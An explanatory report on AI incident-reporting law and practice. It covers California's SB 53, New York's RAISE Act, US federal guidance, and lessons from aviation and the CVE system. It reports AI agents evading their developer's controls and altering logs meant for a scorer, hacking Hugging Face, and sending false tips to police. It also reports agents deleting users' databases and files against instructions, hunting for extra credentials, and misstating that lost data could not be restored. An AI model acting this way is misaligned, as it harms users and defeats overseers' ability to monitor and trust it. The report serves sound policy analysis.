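SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines these as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer must itself have used that much computing power or intend to, so the law does not cover a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model or builds a product on it.

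Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

- **Theft or tampering.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
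- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

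"Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These extra duties apply only to large developers, but any frontier developer must file incident reports, as a California State Assembly analysis of the bill confirms. The news site CalMatters was therefore only partly right when it wrote in December 2025 that the law targets only companies of this size. The fines apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so a smaller frontier developer apparently risks no fine for failing to report an incident.

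The state also has no systematic way to check what developers leave out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

### What a report contains and who can read it

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

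The law requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not require the model's name or version, the cause, or what the developer has changed since. A developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but it does not have to. If two short reports left out the version and the cause, officials could not tell from them whether the same flaw caused both events.

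Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review the reports that developers file, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The public may learn something from a yearly summary, which will contain only anonymised and combined information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no reportable incidents or companies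 failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the definition on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. They found each part of the deception test uncertain.

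In July, it was hard to judge whether the agents had been deceptive. They had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to pass its test, but they might have just been using every means available. Public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR's August report supplied much of the missing evidence. Many agents had wanted to alter the logs they expected a scorer to read, and some had done so on a small scale. That looks much more like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring than anything Arnold and Llerena could cite.

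The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this part of the legal test arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the law to exclude the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording.

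The requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm that the law describes. They add that autonomous hacking skill makes an AI system's actions potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in AI. A prosecutor could answer that the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, both of which the law lists as routes to catastrophe. The requirement also covers what the behaviour demonstrates about future risk, so it could be met even though the damage was limited. A court could reasonably rule either way.

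California's officials thought the answer was clearer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). METR published its evidence about the logs 16 days later. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that ran Pho's article, that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not explain which part of the deception test the attack did not meet.

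Even a clear duty to report would have achieved little in this case. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 19 or 20 July, so it would have had until 3 or 4 August to send Cal OES a short confidential report, but it disclosed their role publicly on 21 July. The duty might have mattered more for DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Visitors from OpenAI's network first viewed the site on 21 June. If the company understood then what its agents were doing, and if the posts had been reportable, the state would have known by 6 July, about two months before the public did.

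### How high should the threshold be?

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and an agent hides something from the developer in one of every 100,000. If every such act had to be reported, that one company would file 100 reports a day, and the serious ones could easily be missed. US regulators had a similar problem with self-driving cars, where reports of minor collisions rarely led to useful action.

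Reporting also takes time, often while companies are still trying to stop the problem. According to SB 53's preamble, the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A badly designed reporting duty can even discourage safety work. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only when they carry out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, they have a reason to do it carelessly or skip it.

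Companies also worry about who will read their reports, which may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that others could exploit. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

The main argument for a lower threshold is that the government would learn little from reports made under the present one, since an event that kills 50 people will be in the news before anyone files one. Arnold and Llerena also find the deception test circular, because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to greater danger, until they have the information that a report should provide.

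Voluntary disclosure has been slow and uneven. In late 2025, only three of the 13 AI companies a Stanford group studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. Fischer and Presta describe two cases from 2026. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

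The objection about noise is the most serious, but it applies mainly to reporting every small act of deception. It is a weak reason to delay reporting until someone is injured when an agent has already broken into another company. A four-part report takes little work, though it would take more if the state asked for logs and an analysis of causes. The records exemption already addresses part of the concern about trade secrets. It addresses less of the concern about lawsuits, because it does not stop the attorney general from using a report.

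In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a state report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, among much broader changes (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Neither proposal is law yet. Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law made to be updated, but the yearly review the law requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Changing the list of critical safety incidents would take new legislation.

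### What the law misses in a diffuse failure

SB 53 requires only the model's developer to report. In the PocketOS case, neither the makers of the Cursor application nor PocketOS had a duty to report in those roles. Anthropic, which had trained the model, had nothing to report either, because the deletion injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and involved no known deception.

The law can also miss a failure that seriously injures many people. Suppose 60 clinics use dosing assistants from different companies, all built on one model. A flaw in the model makes each assistant recommend too much of a drug, and one patient at each clinic is seriously injured. The total exceeds the law's threshold of 50 people, but the law counts only injuries from "a single incident", and these look like 60 separate incidents. Even if a court treated the shared flaw as one incident, the law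 covers only harm from a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or other crime, or escaping control, and recommending a wrong dose is none of these.

The patients' lawyers might argue that the developer had lost control of the model. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but the phrase is a poor fit for a model that answers its user's question incorrectly, so the developer would probably not have to report any of the 60 injuries. Under the EU's definition, by contrast, serious harm to one person's health is enough.

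Small losses are even further from the threshold. The invoicing assistant that overcharges customers by €2 collects an extra €100,000 a month in total. At that rate, the total would take centuries to reach $1 billion.

The clinics, the assistants' makers and the patients could all use the public portal, but it is for reports of critical safety incidents, and these injuries probably do not qualify. Each clinic would also know only about its own patient. Even if Cal OES learned of a shared flaw, its yearly summary would not name the model, so other companies using that model could not learn from the summary that they were at risk.

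### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and credited SB 53 as its basis, according to CalMatters. The RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident as California does, so it is just as doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. The two laws differ in their deadlines and penalties, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's.

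| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer establishes that it happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
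| Reports open to the public | No | No |
| First yearly summary | Due 1 January 2027 | 2028 |

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but when it starts may matter just as much. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has finished investigating. In New York, the deadline starts running once the company has good grounds to believe that an incident has happened. This matters in practice because companies may wait for an investigation to end before they share what they know. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian breach and admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish.

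The New York office in charge of the act opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents to the state.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with a 72-hour limit and essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. From then on, a developer covered by all three laws will have to decide within three days whether an event qualifies, so California's longer deadline will rarely give it more time. Arnold and Llerena criticise some of the state laws for limiting the sharing of what companies reveal about their internal use of models. They argue that evidence of a danger to national security would be of little use if it stayed in a state agency in Illinois.

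### What federal rules require

The federal rules that bind AI developers are general, and none specifically covers dangerous behaviour by a model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main ones. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Some healthcare and financial companies must tell people or regulators about leaks of personal data, and all 50 states also have laws on such leaks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

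These rules may place the duty to report on the victim. If the attack on Hugging Face had exposed its customers' personal data, Hugging Face would have been the obvious company to notify those customers, even though another company's agents had broken in. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test without causing a data breach, a loss to investors or harm to consumers, its developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

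Two bills in Congress could change this. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. The other, a Senate proposal, would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable precautions and let the commerce secretary demand evidence. Neither had become law by the end of November. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

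### What the White House has asked for

At the launch of an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president said the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Trump has called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it.

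The president then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the 20 visa applications its AI had filed, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm, according to Hoefer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

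Companies are not legally required to meet this demand. According to the White House, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. But companies have a practical reason to comply, because Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC and could investigate them under existing law.

The task force has asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a process for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at the October meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

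"Immediately" will need a definition. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the last part of that delay, because most of it passed before Anthropic noticed.

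The task force seems to have softened its approach since. In mid-November, it urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. If this is right, it would partly address the worry about candid reports, but a state attorney general or an injured customer could still sue.

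### The October 2026 practices

The most detailed federal document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST (technical standards), the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (protection of civilian networks and infrastructure). It lists ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The three on reporting are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) confirms that all ten are voluntary.

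The document covers far more kinds of event than SB 53 because it does not require harm. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. It also covers near misses, defined as events that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

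The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits this definition, and the posts on DseWiki and the visa applications very probably do too. The PocketOS deletion may also fit, since the agent broke its safety rules and nobody had asked it to delete the volume. But the document is mainly for developers and says only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

Prompt injection falls outside the definition. If an AI travel agent emails Ines's passport to a stranger because it followed instructions on a web page, the document classes the action as "instructed", since an attacker gave the instructions. This distinction helps engineers because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different fix from one that breaks its limits unprompted. To use it for reporting, though, a company has to know why its agent acted, and in the EchoLeak case outsiders could not tell why even after Microsoft had fixed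 the flaw.

The practices set a much higher standard of evidence than SB 53 does. According to Hoefer, they include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and a report afterwards. They also include a channel through which affected outsiders can report to companies, which could have helped the moderator of DseWiki if he had suspected OpenAI. They don't specify who should do what when a failure involves several companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

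SB 53 could make a voluntary federal document binding. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, and if it does, breaking the document's standards violates California law. The October practices would be an awkward candidate because, although they are stricter about agents that escape control, their definition of a control incident leaves out cases where a person uses a model to build a weapon. SB 53 covers those cases if enough people are hurt.

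## Why do so few incidents become lessons that other companies use?

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had told it to change nothing. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those in development, make restoring data easier, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

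These safeguards protected Replit's customers. Nine months later, an agent in Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database after wrongly assuming it was working in a test environment. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in July 2026 and deleted a developer's live database, which backups only partly restored.

### Agents from six companies

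Other agents deleted files because they got a folder's location wrong. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command to delete three folders but added "~/", which stands for the user's entire home folder. It deleted most of the user's Mac, and Willison (2025) quotes the explanation it gave afterward. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

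A month later, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The agent had mishandled junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

Users of other companies' agents had similar losses:

- **Cursor, June 2025.** An agent failed to delete some old files and then deleted everything on the developer's computer, according to a list of such cases by Adversa AI, a security company.
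- **Google, July 2025.** The company's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files a few days after the Replit case, as the software engineer Jack Vanlightly describes.
- **Amazon, December 2025.** An AI tool reportedly deleted part of Amazon's own cloud system and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed human error, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*.
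- **OpenAI, March 2026.** A user of the Codex app reported that files had disappeared from the desktop and several project folders. The post, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), describes itself as "another confirmed case".

In July 2026, several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or databases. OpenAI had warned of this kind of behaviour two weeks before it released the model. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) describes a case from the model's system card in which a user asked the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 without asking.

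On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the most common cause of the deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users had given the agent full access and turned off its protections. The agent had tried to use the $HOME setting for a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's real home folder. OpenAI promised extra safeguards and a post-mortem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

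Anthropic had fixed a related fault about a week earlier. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* reports that Claude Code began asking for confirmation before running certain deletion commands containing a variable with no known value. Such a command can delete far more than the agent intends. OpenAI could have read about the change, but copying it might not have helped, because the variable in OpenAI's case, $HOME, had a value.

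### What Anthropic learned from its own log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and used it to design auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky commands before Claude Code runs them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a logged incident that closely resembles the PocketOS case. An agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other API tokens. Auto mode is designed to block this, but it is part of Claude Code, so it could not have protected PocketOS, which used Anthropic's model through Cursor.

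Auto mode also misses some dangerous commands. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous commands tested, the true share missed could be about 9% to 30%. The checking model reads the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's tool results. A command to delete a project folder could therefore look harmless even if the agent had just seen that the folder contained a junction.

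Asking a person to approve each command is also only a partial solution. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of requests and that people who see many requests stop reading them carefully.

### What recurrence proves

Failures can recur even when companies have learned from earlier ones. If people use coding agents ten times as much and the agents delete data 80% less often per task, deletions still double. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count cannot show whether the rate is rising. Cyera sells protection against such damage.

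The causes also differed. A fix for a stray "~/" doesn't address problems with junctions, and some users had deliberately turned off existing protections.

The cases show that a known hazard persisted for over a year. In most of them, an agent could permanently delete things its task did not require it to touch, and nothing made it stop first. Anyone who read about the Replit incident in July 2025 could have learned to keep agents away from live data. The evidence of a missed lesson is strongest where a company failed to adopt a protection that others had already described and that would have prevented the failure, so the PocketOS case is better evidence than the $HOME deletions.

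### From a thousand failures to twenty lessons

Suppose AI systems fail 1,000 times in ways from which other companies could learn. The shares in this example are invented:

| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 40% | 400 |
| Someone attributes it to a system and a cause | Half | 200 |
| The company reports it to somebody outside | A fifth | 40 |
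| Other companies receive the lesson | Half | 20 |

More failures are lost at detection, the first step, than at all the other steps combined. But perfect detection alone would raise the final number only from 20 to 50, while perfect reporting alone would raise it to 100. Perfect attribution alone would raise it to 40, as would perfect sharing.

The 20 lessons would also be an unrepresentative sample. A deleted database is likely to get through all four steps, while a €2 overcharge probably fails at the first. Other companies would hear mostly about sudden, obvious failures.

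### Why people keep quiet

Some failures go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look for them. Wei and Heim point out that even regulators may avoid asking for reports that they think will make them look bad. Users who notice a problem usually tell the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. The company that trained an AI model may therefore never hear of a complaint about an application built on it.

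Liability can make causes harder to establish. Companies that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Companies can also choose which of several causes to emphasise. Amazon blamed human error for its outage, while Adversa AI notes that inherited permissions had let the AI tool bypass a rule requiring two people's approval. Both explanations can be true, but people who hear only about human error are less likely to check what their own AI tools are allowed to do.

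Companies probably fear punishment and embarrassment most when they decide whether to report an incident. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if nobody could use the report in court. Companies also use loopholes. Some US states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

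A company that has reported an incident to a regulator may still not want its rivals to know about it. The report could reveal how the company trains or tests its models, and Wei and Heim add that companies are unsure how competition law applies to sharing safety information. Confidential court settlements have also kept product defects from the public.

Even a company that wants to share a lesson may not know whom to tell. The lesson of PocketOS matters to every hosting company whose API deletes data immediately, but nobody has a list of those companies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center solves a similar problem for spills and other accidents by taking reports in one place and forwarding each to the agencies responsible. A centre for AI incidents would also need to know which companies use which models and tools.

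### How aviation separates reporting from investigation

American aviation uses different organisations to collect confidential reports, investigate accidents and enforce the rules. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally can't use the report to punish the pilot. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and NASA regularly warns the industry about hazards the reports reveal.

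When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board can't fine anyone or change the rules. The FAA decides afterward whether to change them. Airlines and manufacturers have a reason to take part in the investigation because they gain access to the evidence, and federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

Copying this arrangement does not guarantee that it will work. The US railway regulator set up a similar reporting system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they did not find it effective.

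Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting schemes, but AI developers' employees have almost none. AI failures also affect many industries. In aviation, a warning about a faulty part can go to every airline that flies the aircraft, but a warning about a model would have to reach hospitals, banks and shops that may not know they use it.

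People who report incidents also have different incentives in aviation and AI. A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection from the regulator. An engineer who finds that an AI agent has misbehaved may be more afraid of their employer, and a promise like NASA's offers little protection against that.

Findings by independent investigators could also go out of date quickly, because developers replace models within months and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. An aircraft type, by contrast, may fly for decades, so a finding about one crash remains useful.

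### How software security numbers its flaws

Software companies share information about security flaws through a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, which began in 1999. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker or another authorised organisation gives the flaw a number and, normally once a fix is ready, publishes a record of the flaw and the versions it affects. Other companies can then automatically check the software they use against the list.

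The number is especially useful when many products contain the same flawed part. In 2014, researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, encryption software that a large share of websites used. Its number, CVE-2014-0160, let the makers of different products refer to the same flaw and tell their customers whether it affected them. A flaw in a widely used AI model can likewise affect many products, whose makers need a common way to refer to it.

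The method could work for some AI failures. A record of the GPT-5.6 deletions could name the model, the Codex application and the full-access setting, so users would know what to change. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, already has the number CVE-2025-32711.

A model's general tendency, such as doing more than the user asked, may cause harm in one application and none in another, so nobody could list the affected products with confidence. Wei and Heim point out that companies can patch a security flaw, but an AI system's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. Retraining may make it rarer without eliminating it.

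A CVE record does not have to explain the cause either, and the public advisories on EchoLeak left it open.

The risk of publishing an incident also depends on what the report reveals. Details of a way around a model's safeguards can help attackers, while a warning that agents may follow junctions and delete the wrong files mainly helps potential victims. Rules for sharing AI failures would need to treat these two kinds of information differently.

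### Can one system both teach and punish?

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found few systems designed both to help the industry learn and to hold companies responsible. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, and they admit fewer when a regulator can fine them for what they report.

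Punishment still has benefits. According to one study, laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because companies became more careful. Mandatory reports can also provide most of a regulator's information. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central MedWatch database.

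One proposed solution is to run two separate reporting systems. Regulators would require reports of the worst events, and a body with no power to punish would collect voluntary reports about the rest. California's SB 53 does not separate the two as clearly, because the attorney general, who enforces the law, can also use developers' reports.

Having several reporting systems can work if they share information. Researchers estimated that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, and at least ten smaller sources added to the main database. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. This makes the data harder to combine.

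Clear rules matter in either kind of system. When NHTSA's requirements on defects were vague, some carmakers gave misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One of them later issued a recall for the same defect.

Wei and Heim use only cases from the United States and do not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits. Their study is therefore more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether AI needs one.

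### Are near misses worth reporting?

Near misses are useful because they are common and nobody has been hurt, so the people involved have less to hide. Their frequency is disputed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The figure 300 has been familiar in workplace safety since 1931, when the insurance researcher Herbert Heinrich claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury.

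Even Heinrich's figures include only 10 harmless accidents for each injury of any kind (300 divided by 30). In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and under 1% caused major harm. Harmless incidents therefore outnumbered those that caused major harm by more than 80 to 1, but outnumbered those that caused any harm by less than 5 to 1.

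The safety consultant Fred Manuele argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because the original records are unavailable. He also disputed the idea that preventing minor accidents reduces serious ones at the same rate, since the two often have different causes. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, supports his second point. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

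The ratio of near misses to harmful events affects how much work a reporting rule would create. If AI agents caused 100 harmful events a year, a duty to report every near miss would produce 30,000 reports at 300 near misses per event, but 500 at five per event. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI agents, and it probably varies a lot by type of failure.

A near miss can be valuable whatever the ratio. Many of the 52 dangerous commands that Anthropic used to test auto mode came from sessions in which an employee had stopped the agent. Engineers could see what the agent had tried to do without first losing a database. An outside agency could start by collecting only near misses that involve permanent deletion, stolen credentials or an escape from a test.

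### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI proposed seven changes to the reporting rules for the most advanced AI models. Each has a cost:

| Recommendation | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Trivial reports could bury serious ones |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Developers run many tests precisely to provoke failures |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Few outsiders have the skills, and they would need access to trade secrets |
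| Require more reliable attribution of agents' actions | Identifiers threaten privacy, and users can remove them |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Stored logs contain private information that someone could steal |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A careless company could escape punishment by confessing |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Details could help attackers and competitors |

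Some of the objection to near-miss reports comes from the companies that would have to file them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers voluntary sharing for less serious events. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad legal duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That risk is real, but a narrow duty to report near misses, such as an agent escaping, would leave most voluntary sharing unaffected.

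Independent investigations have the strongest case, because the agreed scope of METR's review of the Hugging Face attack excluded how training had produced the behaviour. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had already proposed an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

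A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests one for developers who fear that a report will be used against them. Whether this would shield careless companies depends on what the rule protects. A victim can still sue using other evidence if the rule covers only the report, but may get nothing if it covers the failure itself.

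Only the last recommendation is aimed directly at other companies. GovAI notes that current EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn. Developers could tell each other which safeguard failed without revealing the exact method of an attack.

### What companies share voluntarily

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws that could compromise their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams that can act on the information, and says that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" within a year.

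It gives no examples of those improvements, so outsiders cannot judge them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had earlier observed that details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear. Some secrecy is sensible for reports on how to break a model's safeguards, but publishing the number of shared reports and resulting fixes would reveal little.

The forum's membership is also narrow. Anysphere, Replit and Railway do not belong, though a lesson about deletion would be most useful to companies like them. The forum plans to admit more developers of frontier models, but its proposals are less clear about application makers. It warns in its report that useful information can fail to reach people when nobody has the job of receiving it.

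After the DseWiki episode, OpenAI took a more public approach with its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The company had promised the framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE, and published it after 11 days, faster than a legislature would probably have acted.

The main objection to the scheme is that it depends on one company's choices. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted stronger laws so that the public would learn of the next incident no matter which company caused it. People can also disagree about what counts as misalignment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 used the word for destructive actions by an overeager model, while Sottiaux described the later file deletions as an "honest mistake". Other companies could learn from the deletions however they are described.

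### Do early failures give society time to correct course?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that incident reports can provide early warning of larger harms and let regulators correct course. A more optimistic version of the argument holds that modest AI systems will fail first, and that people will learn enough from those failures to prevent worse ones. This conclusion depends on five premises:

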